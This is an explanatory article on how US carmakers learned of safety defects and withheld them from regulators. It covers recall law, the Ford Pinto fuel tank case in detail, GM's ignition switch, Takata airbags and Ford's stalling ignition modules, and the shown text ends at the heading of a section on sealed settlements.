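# What carmakers knew: safety defects hidden from regulators, from the Ford Pinto to driverless cars

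## How a known defect is supposed to reach the regulator

Carmakers in the United States must tell the federal government when they find a dangerous fault in cars they have already sold, and must then repair those cars free of charge. Several have done so years after their own engineers first came across the fault. In the best-known cases, which concern the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto in the 1970s, the ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars of the 2000s, and airbag inflators from the Japanese supplier Takata, people inside the company knew important facts about the hazard long before the regulator did. This could happen because the law leaves most of the finding and reporting of faults to manufacturers.

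### What the law requires

Congress created the system with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, writes minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and fuel systems, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. Nobody in government approves a new model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can later punish a company that certified a vehicle without good grounds. NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Factors* (2016) lists this offence among the violations open to a fine.

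The agency can demand records and require written answers under oath, as the federal judge Jackson noted in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), but it first needs a reason to ask. Owners' complaints sometimes provide one. Since the TREAD Act of 2000, manufacturers have also had to file regular early warning reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, though they still hold the detailed evidence themselves.

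Carmakers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, which is a fault in a vehicle or part that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not a specific standard covers it. The U.S. Code defines "defect" loosely, as including any defect in performance, construction, a component or material, and much of the term's meaning comes from lawsuits that the government fought with GM in the 1970s. NHTSA (2016) summarized those rulings in guidance on automated safety technologies. A part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, where "significant" means only more than a trivial number. Failures caused by owners' foreseeable neglect also count. A part can be defective even if nobody knows why it fails. To judge the risk, NHTSA asks whether the defect will probably cause more than a negligible number of future crashes or injuries. For hazards such as engine fires, even a very small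 expected number is enough.

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA and its customers once it learns of a defect and, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety". It has five working days to tell the agency after a defect "has been determined to be safety related", according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). As early as 1971, NHTSA was answering a truck maker, International Harvester, that wanted fifteen days instead (Carter, *FMVSR Interpretation*).

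### Why the rule turns on "determines"

The regulation uses a passive verb, so it doesn't specify who inside a company must make the determination. The clock also starts only when someone makes that decision. Read literally, the regulation would let a company put off its deadline forever by never deciding.

Jackson rejected that reading in a long dispute over the brakes of GM's 1980 "X-cars". Jackson held that a manufacturer cannot escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion, and that those duties arise when it determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists. NHTSA now counts the five days from when a company "knew or should have known" of the defect. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Hyundai over engine recalls uses that wording. A consent order is a negotiated settlement that sets penalties and duties without a trial.

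Carmakers and NHTSA can disagree about whether and when a company has determined that a safety defect exists. When NHTSA sought $3 million from GM over a late recall of faulty wipers, it complained of a pattern in the timing of the company's "defect determinations", CNN/Money (2005) reported. GM's general counsel answered that there was "legitimate doubt" whether the wipers were a safety problem, and a spokesman called the affair a good-faith disagreement. NHTSA has since refused to treat such disagreement as a reason for a smaller penalty. It will also infer a determination from what a company does. In 2010, according to the 2016 rule, NHTSA argued that Toyota had determined its accelerator pedals to be defective by September 2009, because it sent a technical instruction about them to 31 European countries that month.

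NHTSA can also make the decision itself. It publishes an initial decision, hears the manufacturer's objections, and may then order a recall. It took the first step in its *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026), which concerns Chinese-made inflators that had ruptured twelve times in the United States and killed ten people. Unknown importers had brought them in, probably illegally, so NHTSA could not rely much on a company to come forward, as it usually does.

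### The path of one fault

A brake hose might rub against a bracket whenever the driver turns the steering wheel fully. After some years the hose would wear through, fluid would leak out, and the brake pedal would sink to the floor.

The first sign of a defect may appear before the car goes on sale. A test driver notes a soft pedal, a technician finds a scuffed hose, and the test group sends a report to the brake engineers. At this point only these people, and perhaps the hose supplier, know about the problem. The matter can end there if the engineers blame a harsh test or one badly assembled car, which may be the right explanation. In 1978 GM's test drivers reported that the rear wheels of pre-production X-cars locked too early. GM's president heard of the reports that December, and a task force of about twenty engineers and supporting staff investigated. It concluded that single wheels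 had overheated under test and that this would not happen on the road, and production began on schedule.

Two winters after launch, a dealer's mechanic finds a leaking hose and sends the manufacturer a field report. Another mechanic checks a car with a soft pedal, sees no leak and finds nothing wrong. The industry labels this "consumer concern not duplicated". *Automotive Warranty Management Key Terms*, from the trade body AIAG, cautions that the label does not discount the complaint, but an analyst who later searches for leaking hoses will probably miss it.

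When a dealer replaces a hose, it bills the manufacturer, whose warranty department records the claim mainly as a cost. The department's staff count claims per thousand vehicles, which works better for finding common faults than rare and deadly ones. They also depend on what the mechanic wrote. In its *BMW Warranty Simplification Program (WSP)* (2023), BMW of North America told dealers that it wanted to help them "drastically reduce" the repair notes on claims. Shorter notes save time, but they could leave out the only mention that the pedal went to the floor, though this doesn't show that BMW has ever missed a defect this way. The claims also stop when the warranty expires, even though the hoses are still wearing.

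Then a car fails to stop at a junction and the injured driver sues. The company's lawyers now have crash photographs and an expert's report on the hose, and they may understand the danger better than the brake engineers. Legal privilege protects their advice from disclosure. A confidential settlement can keep other owners from seeing the file, and a lawyer focused on settling one claim may never ask the engineers how many other cars have the same bracket.

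If somebody notices a pattern, a product investigator gathers the evidence. *Chronology of Events for N400*, a Jaguar Land Rover recall filing, shows how long this can take. A "critical concerns" team looked into rising claims for cars that cut out at highway speed, a safety committee opened an investigation on April 21, 2020, and engineers who had reviewed how the factory fitted a battery ground stud reported their first findings on June 23. Investigations can take time for honest reasons. Navistar, a truck maker, told NHTSA that it and a supplier had discussed a faulty batch of heat-treated parts in January, seen a third failure in February, and only later that month identified all the suspect batches. But a company in no hurry could give much the same account, because engineers can always refine a diagnosis, even though the law does not require one.

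The investigator's summary goes to a recall committee, which can order a recall or issue only a service bulletin to dealers. It can also delay the decision by asking for more data. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) limits such delays at GM by forbidding the company to postpone a committee meeting because it has yet to find the precise cause or a remedy. NHTSA also judged Ford too slow to recall cars with faulty rearview cameras. Warranty claims arrived in early 2020, a committee met in May and the recall came in September, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls* (2024).

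The last step is the notice to NHTSA, which must describe the defect and the affected vehicles and include a dated chronology of the events behind the decision, with a summary of warranty claims and field reports. A supplier that sold the same hose to several carmakers must also report. The company writes the chronology, which is often the closest thing to a public history of who learned what. Even when a notice is candid, NHTSA has to notice what matters in it, and the agency has had trouble with this. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), from the DOT Office of Inspector General, made twelve recommendations for how NHTSA finds and investigates defects.

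### Four ways the chain breaks

Failure to recognise means people have the facts but do not see that they amount to a safety hazard. GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position and shut off the engine. They decided this was not a safety concern and sent dealers tips for avoiding the problem, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, a 2015 statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that rests largely on facts GM admitted.

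Failure to escalate means that people who see a hazard do not report it to anyone who can order a recall. By the spring of 2012, GM investigators had linked the same switch to airbags that failed to inflate in crashes that should have triggered them. Staff then kept the inquiry "offline", outside the regular recall process.

Withholding means keeping a known hazard from the regulator, customers or the public. During those months, GM personnel assured NHTSA at least twice that the company acted promptly on safety problems, while withholding one they knew about.

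Falsification means altering test results or reports to make a product look safer than it is. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data on its airbag inflators.

Three of these examples involve the same ignition switch, because the terms describe what people did at a given time, and different people may handle the same defect over the years. Often an outsider cannot tell which break occurred. Occupational Health & Safety's *Hyundai Paying $17.35 Million Civil Penalty in Brake Corrosion Case* (2014) reported NHTSA's determination that Hyundai knew in 2012 that the brake fluid in its Genesis cars did not sufficiently prevent corrosion, and that it sent instructions to dealers when it should have announced a recall. Staff may have thought corrosion was a maintenance matter, or they may have seen the danger and preferred the quieter fix. Hyundai was late either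 way, but the remedy depends on which happened. Better data analysis helps when people fail to see a hazard, but not when they see it and keep quiet, which is the problem that rewards for whistleblowers address.

### What a company knows

In the brake hose example, the test engineer knows that the hose rubs, the warranty analyst knows that replacements are rising, and the lawyer knows that a driver got hurt. None of them knows that the car has a safety defect, and the chief executive has heard nothing. The question is whether the company knows about the defect.

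In 2015 NHTSA proposed treating a company as knowing whatever any of its employees knew, even if they had not told each other or anyone with power to decide, so that slow internal reporting could not excuse a late recall. Carmakers objected. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, said that companies must have time to process information and investigate. Another trade group, Global Automakers, pointed out that an employee may break company policy, and that a company may order new parts while it is still unsure whether it has a safety problem. The final rule allows NHTSA to attribute employees' knowledge to the company but does not require it to. NHTSA said it would consider whether a company's procedures get information to decision makers in good time, and whether staff are trained to follow those procedures and do follow them.

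The rule governs the size of a penalty, within limits that Congress sets. The deadline starts once a carmaker should have known about a defect, even if it didn't. The carmakers had a fair point that separate pieces of information may mean nothing until someone puts them together. But if the law counted only what executives knew, they would have a reason to avoid learning about defects.

So the phrase "GM knew" leaves open who at the company knew. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York used those words about the spring of 2012, but it alleged only that the knowledge had spread from investigating engineers to certain supervisors and lawyers. It did not say that the chief executive or the board knew.

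### What different kinds of evidence can show

Leaked documents show what someone wrote and when, but seldom who read it or what the reader did next. The person who leaks them also chooses which ones come out.

Discovery, the exchange of documents that a court compels before trial, brings out far more, including papers that support the opposite conclusion. These papers can still mislead at first, because an engineer's worried memo doesn't by itself show that the hazard was real. Time's *A $42.5 million agreement* reported in 1983 that a judge had released confidential papers which reportedly indicated that GM knew of the X-car's brake problems before production. Four years later, after 113 days in court and nearly 3,700 exhibits, Jackson found no proof of a defect. X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in skidding accidents. Without a defect, he wrote, the internal papers proved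 only that "brake engineers have yet to devise the infallible braking system".

Investigators hired by a company can reach staff and privileged files that outsiders never see, but the company picks and pays them. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to explain its ignition switch delay, and NHTSA required GM to hand over the full report. A year later, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, addressed its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015) to GM's lawyers, including Valukas. His findings may still be right, but his work for GM is a reason to trust them more where they hurt the company than where they clear it.

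Criminal admissions carry more weight, since a company has little reason to confess to more than prosecutors can prove. GM made its admissions in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company admits facts and accepts terms, and prosecutors later drop the charges if it complies. But lawyers for both sides negotiate the wording, and the charge against GM covered only spring 2012 to February 2014, not the decade before. A civil settlement may contain no admission of wrongdoing. GM admitted in its 2014 consent order that it had broken the five-day rule, but Hyundai, in the order over its engines, agreed to a $140 million penalty while stating that it disagreed with NHTSA's assertions.

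## The Ford Pinto fuel tank, 1967–1981

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car meant to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle and Japanese imports, in September 1970. In 1978 it recalled about 1.4 million Pintos and similar cars because the fuel tank could leak and catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind. Ford's crash tests are better evidence of what it knew than the document many people remember, in which Ford supposedly calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than fixing the tank. That document concerns a different kind of crash, and Ford gave it to the government.

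### A tank behind the rear axle

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Carmakers normally took about 43 months to bring a new model into production. Iacocca allowed just under 25, according to *Pinto Madness*, Mark Dowie's 1977 exposé in Mother Jones, which made the car notorious. Making the machines that stamp a car's parts takes about 18 months, however short the schedule, so Ford started on them while its engineers were still developing the car, which meant that any flaw found late would be expensive to correct.

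Styling also came before engineering, so the engineers had to put the fuel tank behind the rear axle to fit the shape the stylists had chosen. European and Japanese makers preferred to put it above the axle in cars of this size, because a small car has little "crush space", or room at the back to collapse in a collision. The California Court of Appeals found in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) that the Pinto had only 9 or 10 inches of it, far less than any other American car. Its bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and its rear lacked the reinforcing members that Ford built into its overseas models. The differential housing, the bulge in the middle of the axle that holds the gears, had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads.

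A rear-end collision could therefore push the tank forward onto the bolts and puncture it, or tear the filler pipe out of the tank. If the wheel wells separated from the floor, fuel could also spray into the cabin, and then a spark from scraping metal was enough to start a fire.

Because the court was reviewing a verdict against Ford, it resolved every conflict in the evidence in the victims' favor, as appeal courts do. In Ford's defense, Dennis Gioia, a former Ford recall coordinator, wrote in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992) that a tank between the axle and the bumper was standard in the industry at the time. Both descriptions can be right, because the position was ordinary for an American car but the Pinto had unusually little space and metal to protect a tank there.

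### Crash tests and cheap fixes

In 1968 the government proposed Standard 301, a rule on fuel leaks in crashes. By the time Ford was testing the Pinto, the proposal would have required cars made in 1972 to hit a fixed barrier at 20 mph without significant leakage, and cars made from January 1973 to do so at 30 mph. This is a severe test, because backing into a fixed barrier at 20 mph damages a car roughly as much as being hit by an identical car at 40 mph while standing still.

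The Pinto failed even at the lower speed. When Ford hit prototypes from behind with a moving barrier at 21 mph, the impact pushed the fuel tank forward and punctured it, and more fuel leaked than the proposed rule allowed. Being hit by a moving barrier is usually less severe than hitting a wall, because the car can roll away from the blow.

Mother Jones obtained records of eleven crash tests that Ford ran before production, at an average of 31 mph. Some may be the same tests that the court described. Eight of the tanks broke. The three that held were in cars that engineers had modified. One had a plastic baffle between the tank and the differential housing, another had a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper, and the third had a rubber bladder lining the tank. Ford put none of these into the cars it sold.

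A few months after the launch, Ford backed a standard Pinto into a concrete wall at 21 mph. The engineer H. P. Snider wrote in a confidential report that the rear crushed 18 inches in 91 milliseconds, nearly twice the crush space that the court described. *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, a textbook chapter that quotes the report, says the filler pipe came out of the tank and more fuel leaked through a puncture. Some retellings date this test earlier. A student brief of the court case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, puts a 21 mph wall test with the same results before production, but the court described the car as a production Pinto. If the earlier date were right, Ford would have known these results when it launched the car, although the failed prototypes had already revealed the puncture problem.

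The fixes were cheap. The baffle weighed one pound and cost one dollar. The rubber bladder, developed by the tire maker Goodyear, would have cost $5.08 a car, installed. When Ford tested the bladder in December 1970, the tank ruptured but no fuel leaked. A second test in January 1971 also succeeded. Moving the tank above the axle, as Ford did in its European Capri, would have protected it best, but it meant redesigning the back of the car and giving up trunk space. One Ford engineer told Mother Jones that a Pinto with a Capri tank would hold only one set of golf clubs.

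None of this violated a federal standard. Standard 301 was still a proposal when the Pinto went on sale, and its rear-impact rules first applied to 1977 models. But a car can have a safety defect without violating any standard, and Ford had test results directly relevant to whether the Pinto had one.

### Who at Ford knew

Harley Copp, a former executive who had run Ford's crash-testing program, gave the most damaging evidence about senior managers. He testified that the highest level of management decided to produce the Pinto knowing that it could catch fire in low-speed rear-end collisions and that Ford could fix the design at nominal cost.

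An engineer who had worked on the Pinto, and had been a high company official for many years, gave Dowie a different account. Dowie asked whether anyone had gone to Iacocca when the tests showed that the tank was unsafe. "Hell no," the engineer replied, and said Iacocca would have fired that person. By this account, people failed to escalate the problem because they feared Iacocca. Dowie also reported that Ford had rejected the one-dollar baffle because it added cost and weight, so someone at the company had considered it.

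The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because other senior executives could have known what Iacocca had made clear he did not want to hear. Copp's evidence deserves more weight because he testified in court, where Ford could cross-examine him, while the engineer spoke anonymously to a reporter. But Copp was one former executive speaking from memory, and his testimony can't establish what each person in the room had read.

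In 1971 Lou Tubben, a Ford engineer who had worked on the Pinto, got his boss's permission to give a presentation on safer fuel tanks. The boss invited all the company's engineers and the key production planners. Only Tubben and the boss turned up, according to a colleague who spoke to Mother Jones.

### The Grush–Saunby paper

Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the famous document, a seven-page paper titled "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Its best-known table, which Mother Jones reprinted in 1977 as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*, compares the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the harm avoided.

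| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Change to cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.00 million |
| Change to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.50 million |
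| All costs | | | $137.50 million |

By these figures, the change would cost nearly three times what it was worth. Dowie presented the paper as Ford's reason for not changing the Pinto's tank, and many later writers did the same. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wrote in *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires* that the study had suggested it would be "cheaper" for Ford to pay liability for deaths and injuries than to modify the tank.

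The table itself contradicts that reading. Its heading refers to a static rollover test, which checks whether a car leaks fuel when testers turn it over, but the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. The number of vehicles is also far too large to be Pintos alone. Ford made about half a million Pintos a year, and only about two million were on the road by 1977. Grush and Saunby counted cars and light trucks from all manufacturers in the United States because they were estimating what a proposed federal rule would cost the country.

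The calculation also came too late for anyone to have used it in deciding how to build the Pinto. According to Dowie, NHTSA first put a value on a human life, $200,725, in a 1972 report, and the Ford paper used that figure, rounded down. By then the Pinto had been on sale for about two years. Gioia dates the $200,000 figure to 1970, early enough that it could have influenced the design, but his source for this part of the history was Dowie's article, which gives the later date.

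The $200,000 was an estimate of what a death costs society, not of what Ford would have to pay a victim's family, and the paper contains nothing about lawsuits. Although the public had not seen the paper, Ford had shown it to the regulator. Dowie reported that J. C. Echold, Ford's director of automotive safety, attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, as part of Ford's argument against the rule.

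The paper's argument about the rule depends on its injury count and the value assigned to a life. Dowie objected to its assumption of one serious burn injury for every death, since Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center put the ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180 and the other figures unchanged, the benefits rise to about $158 million and exceed the costs. That total is probably too high, because many of the extra burns would be milder than the ones Ford valued at $67,000. With the original injury count, the benefits would equal the costs if each death were valued at about $689,000.

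Regulators who write safety rules have to decide how much protection to require, and NHTSA had itself published the figure for the value of a life, though some readers object to putting any price on one. A company that knows how its own car fails, and which part would prevent it, is in a different position from a regulator. The $11 in the table isn't the price of any Pinto part that Ford tested, although Gioia and others have treated it that way.

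### The recall office votes twice

Gioia became Ford's field recall coordinator in the summer of 1973. He had joined the company a year earlier with an engineering degree and an MBA, planning to make big business more responsible from the inside. He oversaw about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety, and watched incoming reports for new problems. A fault counted as a problem only if it was frequent or directly traceable to a cause.

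The Pinto fires were neither. A field representative wrote of Pintos "lighting up" after rear-end accidents, apparently at very low speeds, but only a few such reports came in. One included photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. The report disturbed Gioia, but he filed it without marking it as a special case.

Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford collected failed parts and vehicles, which some employees called the "Chamber of Horrors". He was revolted, and soon asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues wondered why he had brought it up. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. None of them knew then about the crash tests Ford had run before production.

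The office eventually learned of the tests and took up the case again. This time the staff compared the Pinto with other makers' small cars. The Pinto came out worst, but the others also crumpled badly, and their tanks were likely to rupture at only slightly higher speeds. Gioia and his colleagues again voted not to recommend a recall to the higher levels of the company. He left Ford in 1975.

Gioia later became a professor of management, and he explains his conduct with the psychological idea of a script. A script is a learned pattern for understanding a familiar situation and responding to it. Someone who handles hundreds of defect reports can't think each one through from the beginning, so he sorts them by features he learned to look for in earlier cases. The Pinto reports seemed to describe ordinary accidents. The script also left out ethics and emotion, because a coordinator who felt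 each death would not have been able to do the job. Gioia believes he didn't notice that there was a moral question to weigh.

This is convincing for the first vote, and other evidence supports it. When the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to order a Pinto recall in April 1974, it had reports from lawyers of only three deaths and four serious injuries, so it is plausible that Ford's file was thin too. Gioia also owned a Pinto throughout this period and sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it was a firetrap. But his state of mind is only part of the explanation. Ford's test engineers had seen tanks break in this way years before, and their reports had not reached the office that decided whether to recommend recalls, so even a more thoughtful coordinator with the same file would have lacked the best evidence.

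The second vote fits the theory less well. By then the staff had the test data, and they stopped to compare the Pinto with other cars, so they were hardly acting automatically. Gioia replies that even deliberate thinking depends on learned categories. That may be so, but it would apply to almost any decision, including a decision to recall. A simpler explanation is that the office thought a car couldn't be defective if it was only slightly worse than its rivals.

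That view wasn't absurd, since Judge Jackson gave great weight in the X-car case to evidence that GM's cars skidded into accidents no more often than others. But that evidence came from actual accidents, while Ford's recall office was comparing the speeds at which tanks were likely to break. If every small car had a weak tank, Ford's comparison would make them all look acceptable. It also left out how easily Ford could fix its own tanks.

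Ford's lawyers made the hazard harder to discuss. The legal office forbade staff to use the word "problem" in public, even in service bulletins, because it suggested that the company was at fault. Staff had to write "condition" instead, and "failure" was also forbidden.

Gioia is a good witness to the two votes, although he was writing almost twenty years later about decisions he had come to regret. Some forty years after leaving Ford, he still felt part of the company and caught himself saying "we" about it in The New Yorker's *The engineer's lament*. He had no part in designing the car, and his account can't settle what the executives who approved it knew.

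### "Pinto Madness" and its critics

Dowie's article appeared in the September/October 1977 issue of Mother Jones. Drawing on documents from the Center for Auto Safety's files, he accused Ford of knowingly selling a car that burned people to death, leaving the design unchanged because of a cost-benefit analysis, and spending eight years fighting the standard that would have forced a change. He wrote that, by "conservative estimates", Pinto fires had killed 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and that the number could be as high as 900.

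The legal scholar Gary Schwartz reexamined the case in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He put the number of deaths at 27 and pointed out that the Grush–Saunby paper was about rollovers in American vehicles generally and did not mention liability to victims. After a writer at the trade publication WardsAuto repeated the popular version, a Ford manager who asked for anonymity wrote in to correct it, and WardsAuto then summarized Schwartz's findings. The manager had an obvious interest in defending Ford, but Mother Jones's own copy of the table supports Schwartz's point about rollovers.

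The figure of 27 comes from NHTSA's investigation. The Center for Auto Safety, which had no wish to play down the Pinto's record, gives the agency's count as 38 fire crashes and 26 deaths by fire. NHTSA could count only the cases it heard about, so the true number may be higher. But Dowie's death toll is not credible, because reaching 500 would mean that the agency missed about 19 of every 20 deaths. The lower number was still enough to establish a safety defect.

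His account of the crash tests is much better supported. The court's description agrees on the main point, that Ford's own tests had shown how the tank failed at speeds where people would otherwise survive. The later recall also suggests that a modest fix was possible, since it included a plastic shield much like the baffle Ford had tested before production.

Ford lobbied openly against Standard 301, which is a separate matter from concealment. Mother Jones describes how the company's arguments changed as the government answered them. Ford first argued that car fires were too rare to matter. Government contractors then found that 400,000 cars burned each year and that more than 3,000 people died in them. Ford next argued that rear-end collisions were rare, and NHTSA found that they were seven and a half times as likely to spill fuel as frontal ones. Finally, Ford claimed that most victims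 died from the impact and would have died even without a fire. Investigators examined bodies from burned cars and found a large and growing number with no cuts, bruises or broken bones.

Ford was entitled to argue against rules it disliked, and NHTSA accepted some of its technical objections. But Ford also had its own test results showing how badly one of its cars would do. Dowie reported that Ford had crash-tested the Pinto more than 40 times, and that company officials had denied under oath testing it at all. If they did, they withheld information, which is more serious than the cost-benefit paper. Dowie did not name the officials or the proceeding, so this charge rests on his word.

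### The courts and the recall

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. A faulty carburetor float flooded the engine, and the car stopped in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie braked to between 28 and 37 mph before hitting it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire at once. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body and needed many operations.

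In early 1978, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received about $560,000. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the jurors chose $125 million because they wanted to take more than the $124 million Ford had earned from the Pinto. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981, finding that Ford's institutional mentality had been one of "callous indifference to public safety" (quoted by Gioia). A civil jury needs less proof than a criminal one, and the appeal court asked only whether the evidence could support the verdict. Still, this was the only trial in which jurors heard the crash-test evidence at length and used it to judge Ford's conduct.

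NHTSA had also been slow. It did not act on the Center's April 1974 petition until 1977, when the magazine article appeared and the Center resubmitted the petition. The agency then opened an investigation and ran its own crash tests. In one test, a 1976 Pinto lost all of its fuel in less than a minute after an impact at about 30 mph. On May 8, 1978, NHTSA notified Ford of its initial decision that the Pinto and the nearly identical Mercury Bobcat had a safety defect. Ford agreed to a recall on June 9, after months of "vigorously defending" the fuel system, according to the New York Times abstract in *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*.

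Ford's formal notice of June 15 survives because Clarence Ditlow, the Center's director, filed it with NHTSA in *PE10-031 Docket Submission* (2011) during a later dispute over Jeep fuel tanks. In the notice, Ford repeated its disagreement with the agency. A company would normally use the required chronology to record when it first learned of the problem, but Ford wrote only that the events behind the decision were "presumably" in NHTSA's file. The notice therefore does not mention the prototypes, Snider's report or the votes in the recall office.

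The repair took less than an hour. Dealers fitted a longer filler pipe with a better seal and put a plastic shield in front of the tank. These parts were meant to address the two failures that Ford's testers had seen around the time of the launch. Ford told owners that the parts resembled those it had developed for 1977 models to meet the new standard, but that older cars would still not perform as well as the new ones.

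Dealers could not start the work until September. The Center for Auto Safety counted six deaths in Pinto fires between the announcement and the arrival of the parts. Three of the dead were teenage girls in Indiana, whose 1973 Pinto caught fire on August 10 after a van hit it from behind. A local grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, and Ford became the first corporation to face a criminal trial over a defective product of this kind. Prosecutors had to rely on state law. In the 1960s, Congress had considered making it a federal crime to willfully sell unsafe cars, but Mother Jones reported that the auto industry had lobbied the provision out of the bill.

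According to a 1980 account by the law professor Richard Epstein, Ford had the trial moved to Winamac, a small town about fifty miles away, because it feared local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company on March 13 of that year. The charge was only that Ford had failed to warn owners or offer a repair before the day of the crash. According to the Center for Auto Safety, which had pressed for the recall and is not neutral, the judge excluded NHTSA's investigation and crash tests but admitted tests that favored Ford. The van had been speeding, and the prosecutor had little money. The acquittal shows that the state did not prove its case on the evidence allowed. It does not contradict the finding in *Grimshaw*, because the jurors there decided a different question and saw far more of Ford's papers.

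### Whether anyone decided

From original documents and interviews, the sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) conclude in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that nobody ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, though prosecutors and reporters looked for the people who had. They argue that the Pinto was a routine outcome of the work of separate units inside Ford. They also fault earlier accounts for treating Ford in isolation from the rest of the industry and from the regulators.

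Much of the record fits the argument that each group could follow its usual procedures and still contribute to a car that burned too easily. The stylists set the position of the tank, and toolmakers were already at work when the crash tests began. The test engineers had results that the recall office lacked. NHTSA took eight years to finish a standard and left a petition unanswered for three years. Excluding the Grush–Saunby paper also helps the argument, because it was the only document that looked like a written decision to accept the deaths.

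A related idea is the normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes how a group can gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal, even if nobody breaks a rule or intends any harm. The first time something falls outside the expected limits, people examine it and decide that it is acceptable. When nothing terrible follows, the next instance seems less alarming, and eventually people accept a wider limit.

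Something like this happened in Ford's recall office. Burned cars became part of the job, and Gioia's first shock at the depot faded once his colleagues had applied the usual criteria. The industry also widely believed that small cars were unsafe because of their size, so a crushed rear end could seem normal for a small car. It's harder to apply the idea to the tests before launch, because the engineers still saw a leaking tank as a problem to fix. They fitted a baffle, a steel plate and a bladder to test cars and found some ways to stop the leaks.

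Ford then left those parts out of the car. That could have happened through many small choices about cost and weight, without a meeting at which anyone approved an unsafe design, and in that sense Lee and Ermann may well be right. But Copp testified that top management knew of both the danger and the remedies, which is hard to reconcile with a purely organizational account. That account is also less convincing for the years after the bladder held in December 1970 and again in January 1971, because Ford then had a working fix for a fault it had seen repeatedly, yet kept building the car without one until the 1977 models.

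## Firestone tires, Toyota pedals and early warning reports, 1990s–2014

In the 1980s NHTSA opened and closed five investigations into Ford vehicles that stalled while being driven. A likely cause was the thick film ignition (TFI) module, which regulates the electric current to the spark plugs. Ford mounted the module on the distributor, near the engine block, in 300 models sold between 1983 and 1995. Above 125 degrees Celsius it could cut out and stop the engine, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Court Orders Ford To Recall 1.8 Million Vehicles In California For Stalling*. CBS News reported that an engineer had warned Ford about the heat problem and that Ford's studies confirmed it. Moving the module to a cooler spot would have cost about $4 a vehicle.

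In 1998, lawyers for California owners who were suing Ford in a class action, *Howard v. Ford*, urged NHTSA to look at internal documents that Ford had not produced during the agency's five investigations. Richard Warmer, who represented Ford, wrote in *Judges as regulators* that NHTSA decided the great majority of the documents fell outside what it had asked for, and that it reopened none of the investigations. Even by his account, it seems Ford should have handed over a few. According to CBS News, Alan Kam, who had recently retired as NHTSA's top lawyer for defects, called Ford's conduct the largest cover-up by a car company he had ever seen, and said Ford had claimed not to know why its cars were stalling while it was studying the problem extensively.

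The California judge, Michael Ballachey, sided with the owners. In August 2000 he ruled that Ford had withheld information that NHTSA was entitled to see. In October he ordered Ford to recall up to 1.7 million vehicles, the first time an American judge had ordered a recall independently of NHTSA.

It is less certain that the modules were dangerous. The owners relied on consumer fraud law and did not try to prove that stalling had caused any accidents. Ballachey found that vehicles with the module had a 9 percent worse record of fatal crashes, which matches a study prepared for a plaintiff in another lawsuit. In Just Auto's *Ford Motor Company statement on Howard vs Ford ruling*, Ford replied that government accident reports proved the vehicles were as safe as any others. Ford settled the case in 2001.

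A Ford shareholder, Norman Salsitz, had also sued the company's directors in 2000. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting "Motion to Dismiss the Amended Complaint"* summarizes his allegations. Salsitz alleged that a warranty analysis from January 1984 predicted that 56 percent of the modules would fail within five years or 50,000 miles. He also alleged that Ford's board discussed the cost of the module problem in October 1986, and that federal officials closed an investigation that month partly because Ford had assured them that it knew of no cause.

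The judge had to assume that all this was true, but still dismissed the suit because Salsitz had not alleged that the directors knew anyone was keeping documents from NHTSA. Delivering documents was presumably a job for managers. In the Pinto case, test results failed to reach the recall office. If Salsitz was right, information about the module reached the board but not the regulator.

### Sealed settlements

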